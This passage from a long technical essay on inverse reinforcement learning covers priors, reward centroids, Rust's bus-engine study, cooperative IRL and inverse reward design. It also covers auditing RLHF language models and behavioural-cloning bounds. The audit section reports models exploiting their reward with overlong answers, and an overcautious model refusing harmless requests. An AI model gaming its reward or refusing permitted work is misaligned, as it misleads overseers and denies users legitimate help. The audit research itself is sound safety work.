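$$\int P(r\mid\text{data})\,V_r^\pi(s_0)\,dr = V_{\bar r}^\pi(s_0),\qquad \bar r = \int P(r\mid\text{data})\;r\,dr$$

In the example, the average reward is about (0.01, 0.85), and the best policy for it goes to B and stays there. With more states, the integral generally has no simple solution, so Bayesian methods approximate it by sampling many rewards.

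The prior matters however much data we have. Data eventually eliminate the rewards that don't fit, but two rewards that predict the same behaviour keep their relative probabilities forever. So we can't defend a rough prior in the usual way, by saying that enough data will outweigh it. In the table with the swapped buttons, the two rewards' losses add up to 9 for every policy. If the rewards have equal weights, every policy therefore has the same average loss. If the prior favours one reward even slightly, that decides between going to B and staying in A.

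### Why a uniform prior isn't neutral

A prior that treats all rewards within some limits as equally likely can favour some policies over others, even though it seems the natural choice when nothing is known about the reward. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) prove this in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* for the prior that Ramachandran and Amir proposed, which limits each reward to between −1 and 1.

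In the two-state example with an optimal expert, we can calculate how much. The second column of the table shows how often each policy is optimal when we draw a reward at random between −1 and 1 for each of the four combinations of state and button.

| Policy | Share of rewards | Factor $k_\pi$ |
|---|---|---|
| Move in A, stay in B (the expert) | 34% | 3.2 |
| Stay in A, move in B | 34% | 3.2 |
| Move in A, move in B | 29% | 2.3 |
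| Stay in A, stay in B | 3% | 10 |

Staying in both states is rarely optimal because it requires the two rewards for staying to be almost equal. If one is clearly higher, the expert does better by moving to that state once and staying there. So even before the expert acts, a prior that was meant to be uninformative makes it fairly unlikely that the expert will stay in both states.

Lazzati and Metelli remove the bias by putting the limits on values instead of rewards. Their prior for an optimal expert is uniform over the rewards for which the optimal policy $\pi$ has a value of at most $C_1 k_\pi$ in size in every state, and for which every other action loses at most $C_2$. The factor is

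$$k_\pi = \left|\det(I-\gamma P_\pi)\right|^{-1/|S|}$$

where $P_\pi$ is the matrix of transition probabilities under $\pi$. Converting values into rewards squeezes volumes by an amount that depends on the policy, and $k_\pi$ widens the limits to compensate. In the example it is largest for the policy that the uniform prior neglected, and with it each of the four policies gets a quarter of the rewards. This balance holds in the environment where the expert acted. It can fail in another one.

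### Reward centroids

With this prior, the average over the feasible set, which Lazzati and Metelli call the reward centroid, has an exact formula. For an optimal expert that doesn't randomise, and after rescaling, it is

$$\bar r(s,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the expert visits } s \text{ and takes } a \text{ there}\\ 0 & \text{if the expert visits } s \text{ and takes another action}\\ 1/|A| & \text{if the expert never visits } s\end{cases}$$

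This follows from Metelli and colleagues' formula for feasible rewards. Under the prior, $V$ and $-V$ are equally likely, so the terms in $V$ average to zero. This leaves the loss $\zeta$, which is always zero for the expert's actions and averages $C_2/2$ for the others. In states the expert never visits, each action is best under an equal share of the rewards, so all actions get the same intermediate number.

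Finding the centroid requires no sampling or planning, and the dynamics don't appear in it. A researcher needs only one observation of each state that the expert visits. In the original environment, the best policy for the centroid is also optimal under the true reward, provided the expert behaves as assumed.

Lazzati and Metelli tested the centroid in a new environment, a 10 × 10 grid where the arrow actions were reversed, so that pressing left moved the agent right. The expert had moved right for a few squares and then stopped. An agent planning with the centroid tried to repeat the expert's action in each square the expert had visited. It behaved much like a policy chosen to match the expert's occupancy measure as closely as the new dynamics allow, except that it gave equal importance to every square the expert had visited, however briefly. The results were similar for randomising experts.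 These comparisons show that the method imitates the expert, but they don't show whether the expert would have wanted imitation, because they don't involve a true reward.

Under the soft-optimal model of a noisy expert, the centroid is the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities. Under the Boltzmann-rational model, it is the same logarithm minus its highest value in each state. In the two-state example, this gives 0 for the expert's preferred presses and −0.9 for the others. Both rewards failed the swapped-button test earlier. The centroid for the optimal expert fails it too, because it gives a reward of 1 for pressing "move" in A.

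Averaging gives a different answer if the researcher first rules out rewards that depend on the action. The state-only rewards between −1 and 1 that fit the expert form the triangle described earlier, and their average is its centre of mass, (−0.33, 0.33). An agent planning with that reward goes to B under either wiring.

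## A fifth goal: learning what the demonstrator wants

Sometimes the purpose of IRL is to learn the reward itself. An economist may want to know how much a manager thinks a breakdown costs, and a household robot has to know what its owner wants before it can help. Skalse and Abate contrast this use of IRL, which needs the demonstrator's real preferences, with imitation, where the inferred preferences can be wrong as long as they lead to good copies of the behaviour.

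This goal demands more than the others even if the environment never changes. Suppose someone offers to start the expert in B instead of A. Three of the earlier rewards give different answers about what that offer is worth to the expert:

| Reward | Value from A | Value from B | Gain from starting in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward, (0, 1) | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| Reward shaped by the optimal value | 0 | 0 | 0 |
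| Reward with "stay" anchored at zero | 9 | 0 | −9 |

All three lead to the same behaviour, so someone who knows only the expert's policy can't tell whether the offer would help or harm.

### Harold Zurcher's bus engines

Structural estimation is economists' term for inferring the preferences behind people's choices. The alternative, a reduced-form model, only summarises the choices, as behavioural cloning does. Rawat and Rust illustrate the difference with Denmark's tax on new cars, which has long been among the highest in the world. The tax had varied too little for past data to show how people would respond to a cut, so Gillingham and colleagues estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax and simulated other rates. They found that a lower car tax combined with a higher fuel tax could make most Danes better off, raise more revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions. A model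 that only predicts purchases can't show whether people would be better off.

Rust had similar aims on a smaller scale when he studied Harold Zurcher's decisions about bus engines. He wanted to derive a demand curve showing how many engines the company would replace at different prices. Zurcher gave him maintenance records for 162 buses, and Rust fitted his model to the 104 newest, which provided 8,156 monthly observations.

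If Zurcher had looked only at mileage and always chosen the best action, he would have replaced every engine at the same mileage. The actual figure ranged from 82,400 to 387,300 miles. Rust therefore gave each action's payoff a private random shock, which could stand for a driver's report that a bus was running smoothly or a shortage of free service bays:

$$r(x,\text{keep}) = -c(x) + \varepsilon_0,\qquad r(x,\text{replace}) = -RC - c(0) + \varepsilon_1$$

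Here $x$ is the mileage since the last replacement, $c(x)$ is the monthly running cost, including lost customer goodwill, and $RC$ is the cost of a replacement. Rust's algorithm repeatedly solves the forward problem and adjusts the costs until Zurcher's actual decisions are as probable as possible.

Zurcher's decisions alone don't determine all the numbers in the model. Adding the same amount to both payoffs doesn't change his decisions, so Rust set $c(0) = 0$, which makes $c(x)$ the extra cost of running a worn engine compared with a fresh one. Multiplying all costs and shocks by the same positive number doesn't change his decisions either, so Rust fixed the variance of the shocks.

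The model also assumes that a replacement costs the same at every mileage, which removes most of the remaining ambiguity. Potential shaping would add $\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(x')] - \Phi(x)$ to the reward for replacing. The first term is the same at every mileage because mileage restarts from zero after a replacement. The replacement cost therefore stays the same at every mileage only if $\Phi$ is constant, and setting $c(0) = 0$ rules out any constant other than zero. If worn-out engines cost more to rebuild, the inferred running costs could be wrong even with a perfect fit to Zurcher's decisions. Rawat and Rust warn that such normalisations are "far from innocuous" for this reason.

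The discount factor makes an even bigger difference. Rust compared a far-sighted Zurcher, with a monthly discount factor of 0.9999, to a myopic one who considered only the current month. The company's average replacement cost was $8,062, which lets us convert the estimates into dollars.

| Estimate for all 104 buses, linear running costs | Far-sighted | Myopic |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement cost in model units | 9.76 | 7.31 |
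| Dollars per unit | 826 | 1,104 |
| Extra running cost per month at 200,000 miles | $87 | about $3,100 |

A far-sighted manager will replace an engine to save a small amount every month for years, but a myopic manager would do so only if the old engine were extremely expensive to run. The running cost inferred from the same decisions is therefore about 36 times higher if the manager is assumed to be myopic.

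The statistical evidence for choosing between them is weaker than it first appears. In Rust's test on all the buses together, such a large difference in fit would have a probability of roughly 1 in 3,000 if Zurcher were myopic. But Rust also found that the 1975 buses and the newer ones shouldn't share a single set of costs. Tested separately, the newer buses give a p-value of 0.029 and the 1975 buses 0.053. *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?* (Ferrall, 2021) contrasts the 0.053 with Rust's conclusion that the data "clearly reject" myopia, and reports two types of error in the original analysis. According to its replication files, correcting the data changes the estimates modestly and leaves the p-values essentially the same.

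Other parts of the inferred reward also depend on the researcher's judgement. Rust tried several shapes for the running-cost curve and couldn't reject any of them. He chose a straight line and a square-root curve because they fitted well, were simple and matched what he knew about buses. In *Did Harold Zuercher Have Time-Separable Preferences?*, Lu, Luo and colleagues (2024) fitted a more general model to the same data and rejected a more basic assumption, that Zurcher's preferences take the form of a discounted sum. According to them, wrongly assuming a discounted sum biases conclusions about, for example, an agent's attitude to risk.

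Nobody has a record of Zurcher's true reward to settle these questions, so researchers who test new methods on the bus problem often simulate the decisions. *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025), for example, sets the maintenance cost parameter to 1 and the replacement cost to 5, so the recovered reward can be checked against these values.

Biologists have a similar problem because they can't ask animals what they want. Skalse and Abate cite Yamaguchi and colleagues (2018) as an example of using IRL to understand animal behaviour.

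### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

A robot that has learned what a person wants should help the person get it, rather than want it for itself. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a person who wants coffee in the morning. IRL can infer this from the person's behaviour, but a robot that adopted the person's reward as its own would want to have coffee itself. In the two-state example, a robot that copied the expert's reward would go to B and stay there, even if the expert were stuck in A and needed help.

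Their solution is a game with two players, a human and a robot. At each step both see the state and choose an action, and both receive the same payoff:

$$R(s, a^H, a^R;\theta)$$

Here $a^H$ and $a^R$ are the human's and the robot's actions, and $\theta$ describes what the human wants, which only the human knows. The robot starts with a prior over $\theta$ and learns more about it by watching the human. The robot's objective is always to maximise the human's reward, so if it learns that the human wants coffee, it has a reason to make coffee for the human.

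The game also changes what counts as a good demonstration. Standard IRL assumes that the human acts as if nobody were watching, but a human who wants the robot to help later has a reason to teach it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show this with a game about making paperclips and staples. The human first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1-\theta$, with $\theta$ between 0 and 1.

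Suppose $\theta = 0.49$, so the human likes staples very slightly more. The robot assumes that the human always makes the most valuable pair.

| Human makes | Worth | Robot then makes | Worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |

A human acting alone would do best to make two staples, but the robot then concludes only that $\theta$ is below one half. If it started with all values equally likely, its average estimate is 0.25, so it makes 90 staples. The human can instead make one of each, which gives up 0.02 in the first step but shows that the preference is nearly balanced and gains 4.1 in the second. Making one of each is better whenever 51 is more than both $92\theta$ and $92(1-\theta)$, so for $\theta$ between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55. Within this range, the robot's assumption about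 the human is wrong except at exactly 0.5, but the robot still makes the right supplies.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the same idea in a simulated grid. The human steered a robot for the first half of the time. The robot then started from a random square and acted alone, using a reward it had learned by maximum entropy IRL. The reward was a weighted sum of 3 or 10 features, each strongest around one point on the grid. The experiment used 500 random sets of weights.

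The experiment compared two kinds of demonstration. In the "expert" one, the simulated human collected as much reward as possible. In the "instructive" one, the human gave up some reward to bring the demonstration's feature counts closer to those the robot would expect from the true weights. In one example, the expert demonstration went straight to the highest reward and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the map. The instructive demonstration visited both areas of high reward.

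Robots that watched instructive demonstrations inferred rewards closer to the true one and lost less reward when they acted alone. Another test varied how close to optimal the robot assumed the human to be. The robot lost the least reward at an intermediate setting, because a robot that assumes the human acts purely randomly or perfectly can tell fewer rewards apart.

The simulated teacher had an advantage that a person wouldn't have, because it chose its demonstrations using a model of how the robot learns. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that the best pair of policies assumes coordination that can't be programmed into people. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) relaxes the assumption that the human is rational and presents a much faster way to solve the game. In the paper's larger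 problems, the human again taught, and the robot got more value for the human when it interpreted the behaviour as teaching.

### Inverse reward design

People can also tell a robot what they want by writing a reward function. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, and says the robot should interpret that evidence in light of the environment the designer had in mind.

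In the main example, Alice writes a reward for a robot that should reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. She expects no other terrain, so her reward doesn't mention lava. If the robot later finds lava on its route and takes her reward literally, it may drive through it. But a reward with a large penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour in the environment Alice considered, so her choice of reward doesn't show how she feels about lava.

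To formalise this, let $w^*$ be the weights of the features in the true reward, $\tilde w$ the weights Alice wrote, and $\tilde\phi$ the feature counts that a robot would collect in the original environment by following $\tilde w$. The model assumes that Alice is more likely to write rewards that work well there:

$$P(\tilde w\mid w^*) \;\propto\; \exp\big(\beta\, w^*\!\cdot\tilde\phi\big)$$

Alice is therefore Boltzmann-rational in her choice of reward. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible $w^*$. The exact calculation requires comparing her reward with every other reward she could have written, and solving a planning problem for each. In one approximation, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead treat the behaviour that her reward produces in the original environment as expert demonstrations, and apply ordinary IRL to them. A higher $\beta$ is then equivalent to more demonstrations.

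The calculation leaves the robot uncertain about lava. Planning with the average reward would ignore that uncertainty, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had the robot sample possible rewards and plan for the worst of them. This requires a reference point. An option whose features are all recorded as zero has a reward of zero under every set of weights, so a cautious robot will choose it unless the alternative is better under all of them. Measuring features relative to their average in the training environment worked best.

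"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method on grid maps with no lava in training and 5 percent lava afterwards. In one test, the robot had a separate feature for lava. In another, it had two sensors that always agreed in training, but lava looked like the target to one and like grass to the other. In the hardest tests, the robot had no lava feature and received 50-dimensional observations of each square. Robots using inverse reward design entered lava substantially less often than robots that took the written reward literally. All methods did much worse when the designer's reward used the output of a terrain classifier, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

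The robot avoids lava in these tests because it is cautious about anything Alice didn't consider, not because it has learned that she dislikes lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that the same caution would make it avoid an unexpected pot of gold. They suggest using the uncertainty to decide what to ask the designer.

### Auditing language models

Researchers have recently applied IRL to language models to find out what goals they learned in training. Developers often train these models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They fit a reward model to people's comparisons of responses, then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. The language model may learn to exploit flaws in the scores, for instance by writing longer answers because length raises the score. To audit the language model, researchers use IRL to try to reconstruct the reward from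 its responses.

Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, first trained four small models of 135 to 410 million parameters to be less toxic. They used a public toxicity classifier as the reward so that they would know the true reward in advance. For each model, they then collected 20,000 pairs of responses, each with one response from before this training and one from after, and looked for a reward that scored the later response higher.

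Their method, failure-aware IRL, gives extra weight to pairs that the current reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. A second component of the reward learns only from these failures and has to separate the preferred response from the rejected one more clearly. The method can find failures from the scores alone or use toxicity labels as well. The table shows results for the 410-million-parameter model. The first measure is the chance that the reward scores a random preferred response above a random rejected one. The second is the distance between the recovered and true scores after adjusting for scale and constants, where 0 is a perfect match.

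| Method | Ranking accuracy (AUC) | Distance from true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy IRL | 0.885 | 0.709 |
| Failure-aware, using toxicity labels | 0.909 | 0.628 |
| Failure-aware, using scores alone | 0.922 | 0.822 |

The reward that best identified the preferred responses was the furthest from the reward used in training. Patel and colleagues' own figures show that the version without labels recovered the reward least faithfully, although they write that it did so most faithfully. Only the version with toxicity labels improved on both measures, but those labels already contain much of what an auditor would want to discover.

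Patel and colleagues prove that the extra constraints shrink the set of rewards that fit. That helps only if the true reward remains in the set. If the true reward gives two responses almost equal scores, constraints that force those scores apart exclude it, which may be why the distance increased.

After a 360-million-parameter model was trained again from its original state with the recovered failure-aware reward, about 6 percent of its responses were toxic, compared with 9 percent with the reward recovered by standard IRL and 4 percent with the true reward.

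Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, audited a larger model, Llama-2-7B, after training it separately with five known reward models. They assume that training changes the probability of a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ as follows:

$$\pi_E(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(R(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)}$$

$\pi_0$ is the model before RLHF, $\pi_E$ is the model afterwards, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. A separate network learns to pick out a response from $\pi_E$ when it is mixed with four from $\pi_0$. The network's scores then estimate the reward $R$, apart from a constant for each prompt.

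The rank correlation between the recovered and true rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89 across the five reward models. The recovered and true rewards ranked pairs of responses the same way 84 to 88 percent of the time. When Beigi and colleagues trained new models on the recovered rewards, GPT-4 preferred the new model's responses to the audited model's in 46 to 49 percent of comparisons, where 50 percent would mean no preference.

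They then broke the recovered reward into a sum of contributions from simpler features and looked for features that contributed unusually much in known examples of reward exploitation. For a model that wrote overlong answers, they found 22 such features, including needless elaboration, repetition and unnecessary caveats. For an overcautious model, retraining with a penalty on the suspicious features reduced refusals of harmless requests from 23.4 to 8.2 percent, while refusals of harmful requests rose from 89.8 to 91.2 percent. The method needs roughly 100 to 500 known examples of exploitation, so it is less useful for finding kinds of exploitation that nobody has anticipated.

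### Is the recovered reward the model's objective?

A good fit can't show that a language model is pursuing the recovered reward, because Beigi and colleagues' formula can fit any change in a model's probabilities. If the trained model $\pi_E$ and the original model $\pi_0$ both give every response some probability, the reward $\beta\log(\pi_E/\pi_0)$ fits exactly. It would fit even if $\pi_E$ had learned by copying polite emails, with no reward involved. Treating a whole response as one action removes the ambiguity caused by potential shaping, since no state follows the action. The remaining reward only measures how much more or less likely training made each response.

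Comparing the recovered reward with the one used in training is a stronger test. Both studies could do this because they had chosen the training reward themselves, but an auditor of somebody else's model may not have it. Even with the training reward, a mismatch is hard to interpret. IRL may have failed, or the model may have a problem that an audit should detect, which is that it learned something different from its training reward, such as avoiding certain words instead of avoiding toxicity.

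Training a new model on the recovered reward shows that the reward is enough to reproduce the behaviour. But in the two-state example, the reward for being in B and the penalty for leaving the routine both pass this test. Beigi and colleagues also trained a model on the response pairs with direct preference optimization, which doesn't use a separate reward. GPT-4 preferred this model's responses to the audited model's 49.6 percent of the time, compared with 48.1 percent for the model trained on the recovered reward. A method can therefore reproduce the behaviour without separately describing what the model is trying to achieve.

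Beigi and colleagues changed the reward and retrained to reduce refusals. Such experiments give causal evidence of how the reward's features affect a model trained on them, but the audited model might have arrived at the same behaviour in another way.

An auditor can learn more from situations where the candidate objectives predict different behaviour, as when the buttons were swapped for the two-state expert. Suppose all the polite responses in an audit were also short, so a reward for politeness and a reward for brevity fit equally well. The auditor could give the model prompts where it must choose between a long polite answer and a short rude one. If the model chose the long answer, that would be evidence against the brevity reward, though other objectives that favour the long answer would remain possible.

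## Learning a reward or copying actions when the environment stays the same

A learner that will act in the expert's own environment can copy the expert's actions. Those actions still have the same effects, so the learner doesn't need a reward that transfers to a new environment. Learning a reward is worthwhile here only if it makes the learner perform better than copying would, or lets it learn from fewer demonstrations.

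### Behavioural cloning

Behavioural cloning turns imitation into ordinary supervised learning. The recorded states are the inputs, the expert's actions are the labels, and the learner usually picks the policy that makes those actions most probable:

$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\pi(a_t^i\mid s_t^i)$$

Here $\Pi$ is the set of policies the learner can represent, $n$ is the number of recordings and $T$ is their length. The formula contains no reward and no dynamics. The learner never solves a forward problem or practises in the environment, and it assumes nothing about the expert's motives. It can't tell an expert that wants to be in B from one that dislikes leaving its routine, but this does no harm when the environment stays the same.

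The method had an early success with ALVINN, a 1988 neural network that steered a vehicle using camera images. It had one hidden layer of five units, and according to *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* it drove across North America. Developers of language models use the same method, which they call supervised fine-tuning. The state is the prompt plus the text written so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of one), and the recordings are example answers.

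### How small errors grow

The drawback is that the learner trains on the states the expert visits but has to act in the states it reaches itself. Suppose the expert in the two-state example always starts in B and stays there, so the recordings never show A. At each step in B, a cloned policy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of pressing "move" by mistake. That takes it to A, where it has no data, and suppose it stays there. Without discounting, it loses an average of 4.8 in reward over a task of 100 steps, and 368 over a task of 1,000 steps. A policy that made the same mistakes but went straight back to B would lose only about 0.1 and 1, respectively.

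*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the general bound. If the learner picks the wrong action with probability $\epsilon$ in the states the expert visits, and the loss at each step is at most 1, its total loss over $T$ steps is at most $\epsilon T^2$. The bound is quadratic in $T$ because a mistake can happen at any step and can increase the loss at every remaining step. In some problems, the loss does grow this fast.

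They get a different bound by measuring the error rate in the states that the learner itself visits. If a single wrong action adds at most $u$ to the loss when the expert takes over afterwards, the total loss is at most $uT\epsilon$. In the example $u$ is 1, because the expert would go straight back to B. But the demonstrations never show the expert returning from A, so the cloned policy hasn't learned to do it, and every step it spends in A is a mistake. Its error rate by this measure is about 37 percent in the 1,000-step task, and the bound again comes to about 368.

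One remedy is DAgger, a method from Ross and colleagues in which the learner acts, the expert labels the states the learner reached with the correct actions, and the learner retrains on all the data collected so far. After enough rounds, at least one of the resulting policies has a low error rate on the states it reaches when it acts. The method needs no reward, but the expert has to be available throughout.

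IRL offers another remedy. A learner that has inferred a higher reward for B than for A knows what to do in A. This is why the loss of ordinary IRL methods grows only in proportion to $T$, as the analysis of apprenticeship learning showed. However, the learner needs a model of the environment or a chance to practise in it. Both remedies prepare the learner for its own mistakes, and a reward is useful because it can do this without further help from the expert.

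### When long tasks are no harder to copy

The quadratic bound takes the error rate $\epsilon$ as given, but in practice the rate depends on the data. In the 1,000-step task, ten recordings contain 10,000 correct presses of "stay". A policy that errs once in 1,000 presses would produce these recordings with a probability of about 0.00005, so a maximum likelihood learner that can represent the expert's exact policy will choose that policy instead. Although a longer task is harder to get right, each recording of it also contains more evidence about the expert's policy.

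Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, turned this into a guarantee. If the expert never randomises and its policy is in the finite set $\Pi$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the loss of maximum likelihood cloning is at most

$$8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where $R$ is the largest total reward a trajectory can have. The length of the task doesn't appear separately. With the four policies of the two-state example that never randomise and a 5 percent chance of failure, about 410 recordings guarantee a loss of at most a tenth of $R$, whether the task lasts ten steps or a million.

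The proof works with whole trajectories instead of single steps. The learner loses nothing on a trajectory where it never departs from the expert, and at most $R$ on any other, so its expected loss is at most $R$ times the chance of at least one departure. The older argument estimates the error per step and multiplies it by the number of steps. Foster and colleagues bound the chance of a departure directly and show that it shrinks in proportion to $1/n$.

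The loss can again grow with $T^2$ when the conditions change. If the policy may follow a separate rule at every step, $\log|\Pi|$ grows with $T$. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) proved in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* that without further assumptions no algorithm can avoid this quadratic growth, even if it can query a deterministic expert. Experts that randomise are also harder to copy, because the loss then shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. If the reward at each step can be as high as 1, the number of recordings needed can grow with $T^2$.

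However, Foster and colleagues prove that when a deterministic expert follows the same rule at every step, every algorithm has some problem on which it improves on cloning by at most a constant factor. This holds even for algorithms that know the dynamics, so learning a reward can't bring a larger improvement across all such problems. When they lengthened the task in experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the share of the total reward that the cloned policy lost didn't grow.

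These results are consistent with reports of cloned policies drifting off course. They assume that $\Pi$ contains the expert's policy, but a robot that sees less than its human driver may have no such policy available. Foster and colleagues think that these instabilities are probably real and that current theory is too coarse to explain them.

### Modelling correct answers instead of the demonstrator

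There is also an argument for learning a reward in tasks with only one step, where errors can't compound. In *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) study one such task, answering a question. Many answers may be equally good. Correct proofs of the same theorem, for instance, can differ in method, wording and punctuation. To copy the demonstrator, a learner has to model how the demonstrator chooses among the correct answers, but to answer well it only has to know which answers are correct.

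They compare two assumptions about what the learner knows in advance:

- Under the demonstrator-class assumption, the demonstrator's policy belongs to a known set $\Pi$, and the reward can be anything.
- Under the reward-class assumption, the true reward belongs to a known set $\mathcal{R}$, and the demonstrator's policy can be anything.

When the demonstrator is optimal, assuming a reward class is weaker than assuming a policy class. Any set of policies can be converted into a set of rewards that is no larger, by defining for each policy a reward that is 1 for every answer the policy might produce and 0 for the rest. Converting rewards into policies can produce a far larger set. Suppose a single reward accepts ten answers to each of 100 questions. Even if the demonstrator chooses with equal probability among some subset of the accepted answers for each question, it could be following any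 of about $10^{301}$ policies.

### Two ways for maximum likelihood to fail

In the simplest example, every question has two possible answers, 0 and 1, and there are two candidate rewards. The true reward accepts only 0, so every demonstration shows 0. The other reward accepts both answers. A maximum likelihood learner that considers all policies compatible with either reward will match the demonstrations on the questions it has seen. On new questions it may answer 1, because the reward that accepts both answers also fits the data and the likelihood depends only on the questions already seen. If almost every test question is new, its accuracy can be close to zero.

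That set of policies is too large, so Joshi and colleagues also try a small one, with a single policy per reward that chooses evenly among the answers that are correct under that reward. Maximum likelihood can fail here as well. Suppose there is one question with 200 possible answers. 101 of them are correct under the true reward and 100 under a rival reward, and the only answer correct under both is the one the demonstrator always gives. The rival's policy gives that answer with probability 1/100 and the true reward's policy with probability 1/101, so maximum likelihood selects the rival's policy, which is right 1 percent of the time. More demonstrations only increase that policy's advantage in likelihood.

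These failures are less damaging to fine-tuning than they may seem. In the example with 200 answers, a learner that just memorised the demonstrated answer would always be right. In the first example, most neural networks that had seen only the answer 0 would probably give it to new questions too. The theorems show that a small set of rewards isn't enough to make maximum likelihood safe, but not that maximum likelihood fails with the policies and data developers use.

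### A guarantee that depends on the number of rewards

Joshi and colleagues give a method that does work under the reward-class assumption. For rewards of 0 or 1 and a demonstrator that is always correct, it starts with a weight of 1 on every candidate reward and repeats these steps:

1. Read a question and give the answer with the largest total weight of rewards that accept it.
2. See the demonstrator's answer, and set the weight of every reward that rejects it to zero.
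3. Double the weight of every reward that accepts the demonstrator's answer but rejects the learner's.

The learner never finds out whether its answer was correct, but it makes at most $\log_2|\mathcal{R}|$ mistakes. The rewards under which the learner's answer is correct have at least as much total weight as those under which the demonstrator's is correct, so step 3 never adds more weight than step 2 removes, and the total never exceeds its initial value of $|\mathcal{R}|$. But the true reward's weight doubles whenever the learner is wrong. After $M$ mistakes it is $2^M$, which can't be larger than $|\mathcal{R}|$. With a million candidate rewards, the learner can make at most 19 mistakes, however many questions it faces. A simple vote among the rewards that still fit the demonstrations could make a number of mistakes proportional to $|\mathcal{R}|$.

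In both examples where maximum likelihood failed, this method answers correctly from the first question, because the correct answer is the one that is acceptable under both rewards.

For questions drawn at random, a version of the method that averages over its successive policies has, with probability at least $1-\delta$, a loss of at most

$$\frac{16\log|\mathcal{R}| + 12\log(2/\delta)}{m}$$

after $m$ demonstrations from an optimal demonstrator. With a million rewards and a 5 percent chance of failure, about 2,650 demonstrations are enough to get within 0.1 of perfect accuracy. The number of possible answers doesn't matter.

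The method hedges between all the candidate rewards, much as the apprentice does in Syed and Schapire's game, rather than recovering the demonstrator's reward. Joshi and colleagues distinguish this from traditional IRL, which they say is impossible in their setting from demonstrations alone. Their result supports using rewards to describe the problem, but not trying to identify the true reward.

The method is also far from practical, because a direct implementation stores a weight for every candidate, and a neural network with $N$ parameters of 32 bits each represents up to $2^{32N}$ candidates. Joshi and colleagues leave open which rewards to consider and whether a workable approximation would beat ordinary fine-tuning.

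*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on whether real rewards are simpler than policies. In this method, a language model writes rewards as short Python programs and revises them until they score the expert's states above those of other policies. On the simulated robot Ant, agents trained on these programs scored 5,707 or 6,085, depending on the language model. GAIL with 200 demonstrations scored 5,521, and an agent trained on the true reward scored 6,239. On a humanoid robot, GAIL with 200 demonstrations did better than either version of GRACE. So a short program can capture much of what matters in such tasks, but these robot experiments compare GRACE with other methods that learn from a reward signal, not with behavioural cloning.

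### Fine-tuning as inverse reinforcement learning

For language models, the choice between copying actions and inferring a reward may not be so clear-cut. In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) prove that supervised fine-tuning is a special case of inverse soft Q-learning (IQ-Learn), an inverse reinforcement learning method that searches over action values instead of rewards.

Each choice of soft action values $Q$ implies a soft value $V$, a policy with $\log\pi(a\mid s) = Q(s,a)-V(s)$, and a reward $r(s,a) = Q(s,a)-V(s')$, where $s'$ is the text after adding token $a$. In this setting, IQ-Learn maximises the expert's total reward minus the soft value of the starting state. That is the objective behind the traditional goal, with an entropy bonus added to the best policy's value. Along one expert answer, it equals

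$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big[Q(s_t,a_t)-V(s_{t+1})\big]-V(s_0) \;=\; \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big[Q(s_t,a_t)-V(s_t)\big] \;=\; \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)$$

The intermediate values cancel, leaving the fine-tuning objective. The proof assumes that each token leads to a known next state, that there is no discounting, that the value is zero once the answer ends, and that the method doesn't penalise any rewards. Adding a token to a text satisfies the first assumption exactly, and the others are choices about how to set up the problem.

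The equivalence lets us derive a reward from the fine-tuned model, but that reward contains no new information about the expert. It is the logarithm of the model's probabilities plus arbitrary shaping, as Cao and colleagues' formula already implied. A soft-optimal agent trained on it would recover the fine-tuned model's policy.

Li and colleagues also prove that the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the policy. The proof requires a strongly convex penalty on rewards. The fine-tuning case has no such penalty, so the proof doesn't show that fine-tuning recovers an accurate reward.

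A similar result holds for human preferences. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) compares fitting a policy directly to preference data with RLHF, which fits a reward model first. If rewards and policies correspond one to one and the optimisation is exact, both methods give the same policy. Fitting a reward model first can lose information but cannot add any, yet it often works better in practice. The best supported of the explanations the paper tests resembles Joshi and colleagues' argument. For some tasks, checking an answer is simpler than producing one, so a learner can find a simple reward first and then search only among the policies that are optimal for simple rewards.

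### What the extracted reward adds

Li and colleagues nevertheless get an improvement from their reward, after changing it. They save a copy of the model halfway through fine-tuning and reward each token by

$$\hat r(s,a) = \log\pi_{\text{final}}(a\mid s) - \log\pi_{\text{half}}(a\mid s)$$

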